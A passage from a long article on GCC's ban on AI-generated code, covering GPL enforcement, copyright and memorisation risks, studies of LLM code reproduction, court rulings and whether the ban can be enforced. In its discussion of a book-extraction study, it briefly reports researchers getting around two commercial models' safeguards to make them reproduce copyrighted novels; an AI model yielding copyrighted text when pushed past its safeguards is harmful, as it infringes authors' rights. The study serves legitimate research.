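Vizio replied that federal copyright law displaced any such contract claim. In May 2022, a federal judge sent the case back to state court, finding that the claim contained an "extra element" beyond copyright. According to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024), the state court also rejected Vizio's argument on 29 December 2023 and let the third-party claim continue.

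The court's more recent rulings have been mixed. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reported that on 4 December 2025 the judge tentatively ruled that Vizio had to give the SFC the source code. The judge was leaning towards the argument that the SFC had accepted Vizio's offer. But a tentative ruling isn't final, and the law firm Baker Botts wrote in May 2026 that the court had found factual disputes about who made the SFC's request and when.

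On 23 December 2025, the judge ruled for Vizio on a different point, finding that version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software on its device (DLA Piper, 2026). The ruling would not apply directly to GCC, because the GPLv3 has an explicit rule about installing modified software on consumer products.

The trial was due to start in January 2026, then in August. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) lists the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", and there is no sign of a verdict as of early December. The SFC wants the source code rather than money. Baker Botts expects the SFC to struggle to show how Vizio's conduct harmed it, though the court could still order Vizio to hand over the code.

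The FSF's earlier statements may also count against the third-party argument. In its FAQ, the FSF explains that copyright holders can enforce the GPL because it is a copyright licence, and doesn't mention users. A commenter on LWN argued that such public statements by the licence's author make it harder to claim that developers who chose the GPL meant to let other people enforce it.

A win for the SFC would help with some of the problems that generated code creates, because customers could sue without owning any of the code, registering a copyright or proving who wrote each line. If a company sold a modified GCC, its customers could demand the source code for the whole compiler, including the generated parts, because the GPLv3 requires the complete source for any program it covers.

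A customer could not enforce the GPLv3 as a contract against a company that took only the 700 generated lines. People accept the licence by modifying or propagating a covered work, and copying lines without copyright is neither, so the company would not have agreed to anything.

A new licence could require everyone who downloads GCC to promise not to put even code without copyright in closed products, but US courts disagree about whether such promises are enforceable. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced one that covered a database of telephone listings. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a similar claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google, holding that copyright law displaced it. Even an enforceable promise would bind only the people who made it, so anyone who found the code elsewhere could still use it freely.

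## Can AI-generated code infringe someone else's copyright?

AI-generated code can infringe copyright if an LLM reproduces protected code from its training data without the owner's permission. This risk differs from that of code nobody owns, because the owner of copied code could demand that GCC remove it and could sue the people who distribute it. Distributors could be liable even if they didn't know about the copying.

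During training, an LLM's developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. These adjustments can leave the model able to reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appeared often in the training data, even though it doesn't store a library of files. Researchers call this memorisation. Two programmers who independently write the same function don't infringe each other's copyright, because neither copied. That defence is much harder to use if the function came from an LLM that was trained on the original.

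### Wakely's question and Albert's answer

GCC's policy doesn't mention copied code, but Jonathan Wakely and Christopher Albert argued about it on 17 April on the GCC mailing list (2026). Albert had proposed accepting generated code if a contributor took full responsibility for it. Wakely asked how that contributor could attest that the output wasn't copied almost verbatim from another project. He argued that people who write code themselves know they didn't copy it, but people who use an LLM have to trust that it didn't.

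Albert thought the risk was very low and manageable, and as the signer he was willing to take it. By signing off, he certified that he had the right to submit the code, whether he had typed, pasted or generated it. A person could also paste code from another program without checking, and GCC dealt with that by putting the legal burden on the signer. He cited a GitHub study that had found very little copying. Because GCC is so specialised, he expected any code a modern LLM reproduced to come from GCC itself or another free compiler. Someone could then add the missing credit or rewrite the passage.

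Wakely replied, "If the LLM copied it from elsewhere, how would you know?" He said anyone who asserted that generated code was not copied was "making a claim they can't back up". He distrusted a study by a company that sold the tool, and cited another in which LLMs had reproduced copyrighted books. Even if Albert was willing to take the risk, he wrote, "that doesn't mean the project has to be willing to take it".

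Albert was mostly arguing about how often copying happens, and Wakely about whether a contributor can rule it out. Nobody can tell from a low average rate whether a particular patch contains copied code, so Wakely is right that the signer can't be sure. But he overstates how sure people can be about their own work. In 1976 a US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied another song when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", and a programmer who has read a lot of code could do the same. Wakely's last point is harder to answer, because the owner of copied code never agreed to let Albert take on the risk for everyone else who distributes GCC.

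### How often LLMs reproduce code

Albert's figure came from GitHub (2021), the company behind Copilot, one of the first LLM coding tools. Nearly 300 employees had tried an early version in their daily work, and a GitHub engineer examined its 453,780 suggestions for Python code. A filter found 473 suggestions that overlapped with the training data by at least 60 "words" (about six lines of code), counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. The engineer then discarded near-duplicates, repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that most people would write in the same way. This left 41 suggestions, or about 0.009% of the total.

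A programmer may see hundreds of suggestions a week, so copying would seem more common to them than it looks from that percentage. GitHub also put the rate at one case for every ten weeks of a person's use, or about five a year. Some of those would never reach a finished program, because programmers reject many suggestions.

All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Albert took this to mean that they were boilerplate and standard idioms, too unoriginal for copyright. Many probably were, but an original work keeps its copyright even if people copy it thousands of times. The most common text in the study, the GPL, appeared more than 700,000 times, and the FSF owns its copyright.

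GitHub published the matching passages so that others could check how the engineer had sorted them, which partly addresses Wakely's complaint about the source. The study's age and scope are bigger problems. It tested one early tool on Python, while most of GCC is in C and C++. The filter would also have missed short copies and many copies with renamed variables.

The study that Wakely cited has different limits. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get four commercial LLMs to reproduce 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States. They gave each LLM a short opening passage and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel this way. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two LLMs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reproduced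 95.8% of the novel, but GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0% before it refused to continue. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

These results prove that commercial LLMs can memorise long copyrighted works and reproduce them despite safeguards. They don't measure how often a developer who asks for a bug fix will get someone else's code, because the researchers were trying to extract text and mostly chose books they expected an LLM to have memorised.

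*E2E-SWE* (September 2026) comes closer to ordinary programming. It had 13 LLMs rebuild 186 public software projects from written specifications, then measured how much of the new code also appeared in the original, in stretches of 12 tokens (names, symbols and so on), or roughly a line.

| LLM | Projects with over 50% overlap | Projects with over 75% overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
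| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 2 | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 14.4% |

The seven LLMs not in the table never exceeded 50% either. Twelve tokens is short enough that some matches could be routine code, and rebuilding a public project is much more likely to produce memorised code than fixing a GCC bug is. But routine code can't plausibly explain an overlap of 98%. Since the results vary so much, Albert couldn't safely apply one tool's average to another, or assume that newer LLMs copy less. These differences matter to GCC if its developers accept Anthropic's offer of free access to Claude.

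Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for copies that a text search would miss. They gave four open LLMs the beginnings of functions from each LLM's training data and had them write the rest. To separate memorisation from ordinary skill, they compared each LLM with an earlier or related version that hadn't had the same exposure to those functions. The LLM with more exposure reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word when the other version did not. It reproduced another 0.3% to 3.4% as code that looked different but behaved in almost the same way. This second kind of reproduction was most common in C and Rust.

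The first group is closer to what a court would look for. The second doesn't necessarily infringe, because copyright doesn't protect what a function does. Both rates come from tests that supplied the real start of each function, something a GCC contributor would rarely do by accident.

It's also unclear whether giving an LLM more code as context makes it more or less likely to copy. GitHub found that Copilot mostly quoted existing code at the top of nearly empty files, where it had little context. But *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), which tested ChatGPT, found that extra context sometimes made the output more similar to existing copyleft code. Coding agents read much more of a project than either tool did, which might make them more likely to reproduce GCC's own code when working on GCC.

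### What courts have decided

The best-known lawsuit about generated code is still going on. In 2022, anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and a related tool, Codex. They gave examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without their names or licences. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids removing such information from a copyrighted work in some circumstances.

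On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of that claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury. But they held that Copilot doesn't remove information from an existing copy, because it creates a new work that never contained the information. They refused to consider a separate theory about copying code for training because the programmers had raised it too late.

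This ruling does little to reassure GCC's developers. By then the programmers had only the DMCA claim and two breach of contract claims left, so the court didn't decide whether a nearly identical function infringes ordinary copyright. The contract claims had survived in the trial court in 2024, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), and were not part of the appeal. The ruling may also hurt GCC's authors, who would have trouble using the same DMCA provision if an LLM reproduced GCC's code without its licence.

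American courts have said more about training LLMs than about their output. As Ahmed and colleagues note, judges in two earlier cases found that training an LLM can be fair use, an exception to copyright, but the writers who sued had not shown that the LLMs could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine songs, which two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model had memorised and could reproduce. It held that storing the lyrics in the model was itself copying. The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed in December, according to MME (2026), and the case is before a higher court in Munich.

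The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, the model and the output, and compared memorisation to compressing a song into an MP3 file. But in an earlier case brought by the picture agency Getty, a British court found that a model did not contain copies.

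In both German cases, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued the company that ran the AI system, not its users. But GEMA also wants licence fees when users publish the output, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An owner of copied code could make a similar demand of an open-source project, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

### The chardet rewrite

The dispute over chardet, the text-encoding library, also depends on whether an LLM copied existing code. Mark Pilgrim released the original in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence often used for libraries. In March 2026 the library's longtime maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used Claude Code to produce version 7.0.0, a "ground-up" rewrite under the MIT licence. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Pilgrim objected, saying the maintainers had no right to change the licence.

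Developers who want to reimplement a program safely sometimes use a "clean room". One group studies the original and describes what it does. A second group, which has never seen the code, writes the new version from that description. Claude couldn't properly serve as the second group. Blanchard's detailed account of the work, *chardet rewrite controversy*, includes the heading "Claude already knows chardet".

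A clean room is good evidence that nobody copied, but the law doesn't require one. The test is whether protected parts of the old code survive in the new. Blanchard ran JPlag, a program for detecting plagiarism in code, and found an average similarity of 0.04%, according to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable material from the old versions in the new one.

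On the evidence so far, Fontana has the better argument about copying. The low similarity score doesn't rule out copying of the program's overall structure, which copyright can sometimes protect, but Blanchard's critics would need to identify structure that was copied. They know which program to compare, whereas a GCC maintainer who receives a generated patch would first have to guess where it might have come from.

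### Filters and indemnities

Software can help with that search. Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions longer than about 150 characters if they match public code on GitHub. In 2023 GitHub added a feature that shows the matching code, its location and its licence. The company's research indicated that fewer than 1% of suggestions had a match (GitHub, 2023). That is far above 0.009%, but the smaller figure counts only long overlaps that the engineer considered real quotations. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a research tool that searches the web for the likely origin of generated code.

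GCC could ask contributors to run such a tool, and it would probably catch some plain copies. But a clean result wouldn't prove much, since a search of public code can't find a match in private code. Text comparison also often misses reworded code. For one of the LLMs that Meeus and colleagues tested, it missed about 92% of the functions that behaved like the originals.

In the Hacker News discussion of GCC's ban, one commenter argued that copying isn't a problem in practice because every major AI company checks generated code against its training data. The overlaps of up to 98% in *E2E-SWE* make that hard to believe. The commenter also pointed out that the companies are confident enough to offer indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost if someone sues a customer over the output.

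Those promises are narrow, at least in the passages quoted in the discussion. Microsoft's covers commercial customers who used its built-in filters, and OpenAI's covers enterprise customers. They might protect a company whose employee sends GCC a patch, but they wouldn't normally protect GCC, the FSF or a Linux distributor that ships the compiler, because none of them bought the service that produced the patch. A volunteer who runs an open model at home has no vendor to indemnify them. Even a valid indemnity covers only the expense of a claim, and GCC would still need the copyright owner's permission to keep the code.

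### Which licences conflict with GCC's

If a generated patch does contain someone else's code, what GCC has to do depends on the original licence.

| Source of the copied code | Could GCC keep it in the compiler? |
|---|---|
| GCC itself | Yes, since the GPLv3 already covers it |
| A project under the MIT, modern BSD or Apache 2.0 licence | Yes, with the required notices |
| A project under "GPL version 2 or later" | Yes, by choosing version 3 |
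| A project under GPL version 2 only | No, unless the owner agrees |
| Proprietary code, or public code with no licence | No, unless the owner agrees |

Code from the first three rows can still infringe if the notices are missing, but GCC can usually fix that by adding them. Albert argued that, among free compilers, only those under GPL version 2 alone, such as the old Open64, could cause a real conflict. He was probably right about compilers, but GCC also needs ordinary code for tasks such as sorting, managing memory and reading files. An LLM could reproduce that code from any kind of program, such as the Linux kernel, which is mostly under GPL version 2 only.

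Albert also left out proprietary code. Public repositories sometimes contain code that its owner never licensed for reuse. Meeus and colleagues add that AI companies increasingly take training data from users' coding sessions, which may include a company's private code. If proprietary code reached GCC, its owner would be more likely to object, and less likely to grant a licence, than another free software project would.

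### Code that ends up in users' programs

Copied code would do more damage in GCC's runtime libraries than in the compiler, because programs built with GCC may contain parts of them. One of these libraries, libgcc, supplies operations that a processor lacks, such as dividing very large numbers. Another, libstdc++, supplies the standard features of C++, and GCC compiles much of it directly into each program that uses it.

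Under the plain GPLv3, a company that distributed a program containing this code would have to release the program's source. To avoid this, GCC adds the GCC Runtime Library Exception to these libraries' licence, so that people can distribute programs they build with GCC on terms they choose. But only the copyright owner of a piece of code can grant an exception for it.

If an LLM reproduces 30 lines from another GPLv3 program and a contributor submits them, GCC could keep them in the compiler by adding the right notices. They would be a problem in libstdc++, however, because their owner never agreed to the exception. Every closed-source program that included them might violate the GPLv3, even though the companies selling them had done nothing unusual. Even code copied into libstdc++ from GCC's own compiler could cause this problem if it belonged to one of the contributors who have kept their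 copyright since 2021. Albert's most reassuring case, in which the LLM only reproduces GCC, is therefore less reassuring for the libraries.

GCC could remove the lines from its next release, but they would remain in programs people had already built and sold, including software in devices that nobody updates. This would justify a stricter rule for the runtime libraries than for the compiler. GCC's policy applies the same rule to both, and it exempts code from other projects even when that code is a runtime library, such as libsanitizer.

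## Is the ban about copyright or about code quality?

The main rule is almost certainly about copyright, because GCC declines a long generated patch however good it is. Concerns about quality and reviewers' time fit some of the surrounding rules better, such as the requirement that a person understand every change. GCC's developers discussed both concerns before the announcement, and the press and the public have since disagreed about which one explains the ban.

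### How the press and readers explained it

Linuxiac attributes the ban to copyright, and Slashdot repeats that explanation. Developpez.com's summary of *GCC adopte une politique interdisant les contributions de code* instead groups GCC with the Zig foundation, the Ladybird browser and Godot, and gives the poor quality of generated code as the recurring reason.

Many early Slashdot comments were about copyright. One reader, gweihir, called generated code "a really bad legal minefield". Others were more concerned with code quality. One argued that GCC is largely complete, so stability matters more than speed. Another described watching a coworker's AI tool fix bugs by breaking code that used to work, because it no longer had the original reasons for that code. Someone replied that human programmers do this too.

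On Hacker News, one commenter defended the policy because GCC builds countless other programs, and nobody wants unintended behaviour in them. Another replied that this would be an excellent reason, but the wording about legal significance suggested that the real one was copyright. Most of the commenters have no evident role in GCC, so their opinions show how readers understood the ban but are poor evidence of why GCC adopted it.

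### Which explanation fits the policy?

Copyright explains the main rule much better than code quality does. Its length threshold comes from GNU's rules on copyright papers, and length is a poor guide to quality in a compiler. A one-character mistake in an optimisation pass can do great harm, while 200 lines of new error messages may do very little harm. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* points out that a 14-line patch can satisfy the rule and still be unwelcome.

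Careful review doesn't exempt a long AI-generated patch from the ban either. In the Hacker News discussion, a developer of another compiler described having an agent work on a narrow, well-defined task in the background, then going through the result line by line and editing freely before anyone else sees it. A maintainer who cared only about quality might welcome such a patch, but GCC declines it if it is legally significant, because it derives from generated code.

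The exception for tests fits a quality objection better than a copyright one, because a mistake in a test can't damage anyone's program. However, Siddhesh Poyarekar's argument about the ownership of tests could also explain the exception.

GCC also requires submitters to understand their changes and answer questions about them, which has little to do with who owns the code. This helps reviewers and gives them someone to ask when something breaks. But the requirement also covers hand-written patches, so it doesn't explain why GCC treats long generated ones differently. The exemption for imported code is probably just practical, since neither copyright nor code quality explains it. Generated code from LLVM doesn't become legally safer or more likely to be correct because LLVM accepted it first.

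Jonathan Wakely gave only legal reasons for the April draft, which supports the copyright explanation. But the steering committee's members may have had different reasons. A member who mainly disliked the quality of generated code could have supported a copyright rule because it keeps most of that code out.

### What GCC's developers said about quality

Richard Biener raised the main worry about quality on the GCC mailing list (2026) on 17 April. He wrote that few people know the existing code well in wide areas of GCC, and that LLMs are so convincing when wrong that the code might get worse. He added that the underlying problem was the unmaintained code, and that any contribution to it carried this risk. He partly agreed with Christopher Albert's proposal to accept generated code if a person took full responsibility for it, but he found it hard to trust people with no track record to follow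 such a flexible rule in the right spirit.

According to GCC Newspaper, Biener hoped LLMs could finish "long neglected partial transitions", in which developers introduce a better way of doing something inside the compiler but convert only some of the code. A small conversion in February 2026, for example, replaced GCC's own CONST_CAST with the standard C++ equivalent in eight files of the Fortran front end. In such work, an LLM has plenty of finished examples to follow, and a reviewer knows what the result should look like. A new feature offers less guidance and requires more design decisions. Biener wrote, "I do not think LLMs are ready to implement new compiler features."

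Eric Botcazou called this a safe and sensible middle ground. He suggested limiting changes to a local part of the code, so that "any mistakes made are also local".

GCC's policy does not follow this advice. A transition that involves more than repetitive edits will usually exceed 15 lines, so GCC would decline it if an LLM wrote it. Yet maintainers may accept a ten-line generated fix in a part of the optimiser that hardly anyone understands, which is where Biener saw the danger. A rule based on his and Botcazou's views would sort patches by what they do and how far their effects reach. The committee instead chose GNU's copyright threshold, which is strong evidence that quality was not its main concern.

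Thomas Koenig argued that reviewers should take special care with patches containing generated code, although he wasn't sure how to make that a formal requirement. Giacomo Tesio said his company makes developers include their prompts in the commit, along with the name and version of the tool. He said the developers had learned from this, over time, what kinds of problems to look for. Koenig worried that prompts would clutter the commits. Botcazou thought prompts would be obsolete within months and should not replace a description written for people. GCC's policy requires neither prompts nor extra review, but reviewers can at least use the Assisted-by tag to decide when to look more closely.

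### How Albert's patches fared

Anyone who argues that AI-assisted code is too poor for GCC has to account for Albert's patches. GCC Newspaper reports that when the link to his list of AI-assisted commits was broken, he made the whole repository public so that people could also see how he worked.

He told the mailing list that in at least some cases the AI tools had done more than supply ideas. He had reviewed, tested and signed off every patch, and he doubted he could have fixed so many bugs so well and so quickly without the tools. He had not publicly disclosed his use of AI, because he feared people would reject the patches immediately, but he had been more open with the reviewers.

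The Fortran front end's change log from GCC (2026) names Albert in 26 entries between 14 February and 13 April, about a third of the total and more than anyone else. Most of his fixes were for bugs that had been open for years. The oldest, number 79524, dates from about 2017, judging by GCC's sequential bug numbers. One fix stops the compiler from giving a false warning about array bounds when an inner loop may never run.

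Some of the patches soon needed more work:

- A change on 12 March cleaned up after a faulty declaration. Three days later, Albert changed the order of that cleanup and added a check before the compiler freed memory that was still shared.
- On 7 April, he made the compiler return an empty value when it met an expression it didn't expect. Two days later, he made it report an error first. In July, Jerry DeLisle changed the same function again for the same bug.
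- A helper function from 14 February missed some loops when counting them, and Albert corrected it on 25 February.

An earlier and larger patch caused more trouble. In November 2025, DeLisle committed a fix that Albert had signed off on. It dealt with copying data structures that contain others of their own type. According to the commit history from GCC (2025), the fix added 140 lines to the Fortran runtime library alone. The next day, they had to stop the compiler from recursing endlessly on some of these structures. Two days after that, Mark Wielaard regenerated two build files because one of the commits had used the wrong version of a build tool. In January, DeLisle removed a condition that the fix had introduced because it made programs allocate memory twice for some arrays. Albert's list may not include this patch, so it is weaker evidence about AI than the 26 entries.

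Patches that credit no AI tool need repairs too. On 11 June, Koenig added a large set of warnings about variables that a program sets but never uses, or uses but never sets. By the end of the month, the log had four more entries correcting or adjusting that work, including one where Martin Jambor added a check for a missing value. GCC also reversed patches by two other contributors in January and February. The log through mid-July shows no reversal of any of Albert's 26 patches.

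This record is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI-assisted patches are generally too poor to merge. It doesn't show that they are as good as other patches, because the log lists only what reviewers accepted, and nobody appears to have compared how often each kind needs repair. The patches also cover only one front end.

Albert also had a lot of expert help. DeLisle, who signs himself Jerry D on the list, wrote that an LLM working without a person will produce garbage (Jerry D, 2026). He thought Albert's work succeeded because Albert went back and forth with the tool and several reviewers did real testing. DeLisle had committed some of Albert's work himself, so he was not a neutral judge, but the repairs support his point that people had to stay involved.

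The sharpest criticism of Albert's patches was about his use of LLMs, not the patches' quality. Andrea Pinski wrote on the GCC mailing list (2026) that GCC should have rejected the patches, and should do so now because Albert had not disclosed that use. Pinski also objected that LLMs are closed to many people, harm the environment and may produce code with legal problems. The message did not identify a fault in any particular patch.

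Albert's name does not appear in the Fortran log again between 13 April and mid-July, but Paul Thomas, one of the front end's most active developers, credited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in entries on 4 and 7 June. On 20 October, nearly three months after the ban, Thomas wrote "assisted by Claude Haiku" in another entry, which lists two new functions. The log doesn't show whether Claude wrote any of that code, but it suggests that at least one experienced GCC developer still finds LLMs useful.

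### Evidence from outside GCC

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers of three Python projects judged 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers also rejecting some human-written patches that the projects had accepted.

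The study probably understates what a careful contributor can achieve with an LLM today. Its patches came from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. GCC patches often go through several rounds of review, as Albert's did.

An experiment at Anthropic in February 2026 was closer to GCC's own work. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust for about $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long. It could build the Linux kernel for three families of processors, and it passed about 99% of GCC's "torture tests", which are programs meant to expose compiler bugs.

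The new compiler was much less useful than GCC. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC did with its optimisations off. It also relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. The agents also had a great advantage because Carlini could use GCC to check their output.

Two months before Biener doubted that LLMs were ready to write new compiler features, the experiment showed that they could write many such features in a program they wrote themselves. But his doubt was about GCC, where new code has to fit into millions of existing lines and other people have to maintain it. Models have improved considerably since, so neither the experiment nor his remark is a good guide to what the best ones could do for GCC now.

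### The cost of reviewing a correct patch

Even a correct patch can take more of GCC reviewers' time than it is worth. Before accepting it, a reviewer has to work out what it does, whether another approach would be better, and what else in the compiler it could affect. An LLM can cut the time needed to write a patch from days to minutes, but reviewing it may take as long as before.

The Fortran log has about 80 entries for the two months when Albert was active. Of these, 26 name him, and four people account for 45 of the other 53. Three contributors working at Albert's pace would have produced about as many patches as everyone working on the front end did together, and a small group of experts would have had to review them. GCC doesn't appear to publish figures on review times or the number of generated patches it receives, so it is hard to know whether LLMs have overloaded its maintainers.

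Maintainers of other projects complained about AI-generated contributions on Hacker News. One rejects large AI-written patches for problems that ten lines could have solved. If a fault appears 18 months after accepting such a patch and its author has moved on, the maintainer wrote, "now it's my bug". Another commenter described agents that send patches to popular projects and answer the maintainers' questions, while the person who set them up doesn't know about the particular patch. Albert called the automatically generated contributions to one of his own projects completely useless.

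LLVM allows generated code but directly addresses the time maintainers spend reviewing it. Contributors must read and review the code before asking anyone else to. They should also be confident that it is good enough to make a review "a good use of scarce maintainer time". This policy would exclude a careless 12-line patch that is short enough for GCC's rule, and allow a careful 200-line patch that GCC would decline.

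Long-term maintenance is a separate concern. People who write a fix by hand usually learn how that part of the compiler works, and some of them go on to maintain it. Someone who submits a generated fix may learn less, even if they can answer a reviewer's questions about it. In the neglected areas that Biener described, GCC could end up with more code without gaining anyone who knows it. On the other hand, those areas also have old bugs that nobody has had time to fix, and Albert fixed more than a dozen of them.

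The ban also has drawbacks. One Hacker News commenter was working on GCC patches that would let programs make Linux system calls directly. They wrote the first version by hand and lost it when their hard drive failed. An LLM helped them restart and get further than before, but they now won't submit the result. Others in the discussion doubted that GCC needed the feature or that its maintainers would have accepted it. If the doubters are right, GCC has lost little, and its maintainers have one less patch to review.

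### Why the reason matters

If GCC's main objection were to quality, better models would weaken it. The committee could have maintainers judge a sample of recent AI-written patches and relax the rule if the results were good. But under the US Copyright Office's approach, a better model doesn't give its user any more claim to copyright in the output unless it also gives the user more control over how the code is written. A better model could also still reproduce someone else's code.

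A change in the law would have the opposite effect. If a US court decided that people can become authors by directing an AI closely, as Jason Allen argues, many long AI-generated patches could be protected by copyright. This would answer one of Wakely's objections, but it wouldn't resolve his worry about copied code or make the patches more correct or easier to review.

The shortage of reviewers could remain a problem even if LLMs wrote excellent code and its legal status were clear. GCC would still need people to read the code, at least as long as the policy rules out review by AI alone.

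## Can the ban be enforced?

GCC can enforce the ban against people who admit to using an LLM, and often against people who submit generated code they don't understand. It has no reliable way to catch a skilled programmer who checks generated code carefully and leaves out the Assisted-by tag. GCC's policy doesn't specify a detection tool or a penalty, so the ban depends mostly on contributors' honesty.

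### What reviewers have to go on

If a contributor emails GCC a 60-line patch with no tag, a reviewer can see which lines would change, but not how the contributor wrote them. The reviewer can look for needless code, odd comments or a strange mistake, but people produce all of these too. A neat patch used to suggest that its author had worked carefully on it. Polished work no longer indicates "effort and understanding", according to *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026), which explains the rules for the Rust language's main repository.

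The reviewer can also ask questions, since GCC requires the submitter to understand the patch and be ready to discuss it. A submitter who can't explain why a check comes before a loop probably didn't write the code. But good answers don't prove that they did. They may have studied a generated patch until they could defend it, or pasted the reviewer's questions into a chatbot.

Reputation matters more at GCC than at many projects, because many of its contributors work on it for their employers and post under the same names for years. But reputation does little to deter strangers. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* summarises a comment by wtarreau, a developer of the network software HAProxy, about AI-generated submissions from throwaway accounts whose owners soon disappear. GCC's sign-off rule helps a little because it requires a known name, except for small changes.

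Reviewers can also suspect the wrong person. A participant in *GCC bans AI contributions*, a discussion on an Ada programming language forum, wrote that someone on GCC's bug site had already mistaken human-written code for AI output. The participant gave no details, but pointed out that GCC has no stated test for generated code and no appeal process. A contributor could presumably complain to the steering committee, but their best evidence would be saved drafts of the patch, which not everyone keeps.

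Some projects ask contributors directly about LLM use. COSMIC, a Linux desktop from the computer maker System76, requires them to confirm that a submission contains no LLM-generated code, comments or descriptions, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026). At GCC, a missing tag only implies that a submission has no such content, and a newcomer may leave the tag out without knowing the rule exists. Contributors to COSMIC can still lie, but having to confirm makes an honest oversight less likely, and a false confirmation is easier to recognise as a lie than a missing tag.

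### Does the ban punish honesty?

A contributor who tags a 60-line fix as AI-generated gives GCC a reason to decline it, but the same fix may well be accepted without the tag. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* quotes quotemstr, a commenter on the news site LWN, who objected that "unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty".

Christopher Albert was afraid to disclose his AI use publicly, and the Emacs developers rejected the 92-line patch. Both cases support part of this argument, but neither shows that a ban makes people lie. Albert had been more open with his reviewers than in public, and the Emacs contributor told the truth.

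Another LWN commenter, dskoll, expected people who deliberately break rules to "eventually slip up". They would have to give consistent answers for years about code they didn't write. That would be hard for a regular GCC contributor, who may have to fix the same code several releases later. But programmers often forget the details of their own old code, so a slip may not look suspicious.

The commenters also disagreed about whether reviewers can recognise generated code. One, alx.manpages, maintains man pages, the command-line manuals on Unix-like systems. He finds AI use easy to spot in longer patches from people who don't contribute regularly, because the patches contain basic mistakes two lines away from code that does the same thing perfectly. When he challenged such contributors, they admitted using AI. Some rewrote the patch by hand, and others left. Rewriting might not satisfy GCC's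 ban, because the new version could still be "derived from" the generated one.

bluca, a developer of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, took the opposite view. With a recent model and a competent programmer, he wrote, the result is "simply indistinguishable" from other work. systemd used to require contributors to credit AI in a "Co-developed-by" line, but dropped the requirement because it had become pointless. The Linux kernel's developers have also decided to stop requiring an AI tag, though maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, according to LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026).

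Both could be right, since alx.manpages was talking about occasional contributors and bluca about competent programmers. systemd's reason for dropping the label is also weaker at GCC. A label meant to warn reviewers about bad code is no longer useful once AI-assisted code is as good as the rest. GCC could still use one to find lines that may lack copyright or reproduce someone else's work, but only where contributors had disclosed using AI.

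### The patches nobody suspects

Suppose 100 strangers send a maintainer generated patches without saying so, and 30 of the patches contain obvious mistakes. The maintainer challenges those 30 people, and they all confess. Every suspicion was correct, but the other 70 generated patches went unnoticed. Confessions are therefore evidence that a maintainer's accusations are usually right, but they can't be used to estimate how many cases the maintainer misses.

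A fair test of whether reviewers can recognize AI-generated code would give them a mix of AI-generated and human-written patches without telling them which were which. Nobody appears to have run such a test with GCC's maintainers. Albert's accepted patches are no substitute, because some of the reviewers knew how he worked.

*What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* calls this survivorship bias and concludes that the policy mostly affects "the honest middle". Maintainers would reject bad patches even without an AI policy, and skilled people who hide their use of AI go unnoticed, which leaves competent contributors who disclose it. Rejecting their patches would have almost no benefit if GCC only wanted to keep out bad code. But the ban is based on copyright, and it is meant to exclude good generated patches because they may have the same copyright problems as bad ones.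 In practice, GCC rejects the honest contributor's patch and accepts an equally risky one from someone who hid their use of AI.

### Could software detect generated code?

Detection software looks for statistical differences between what people and LLMs write. Most early tools were designed for ordinary prose and work badly on code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them and attributed their poor results to the differences in grammar and meaning between code and natural language.

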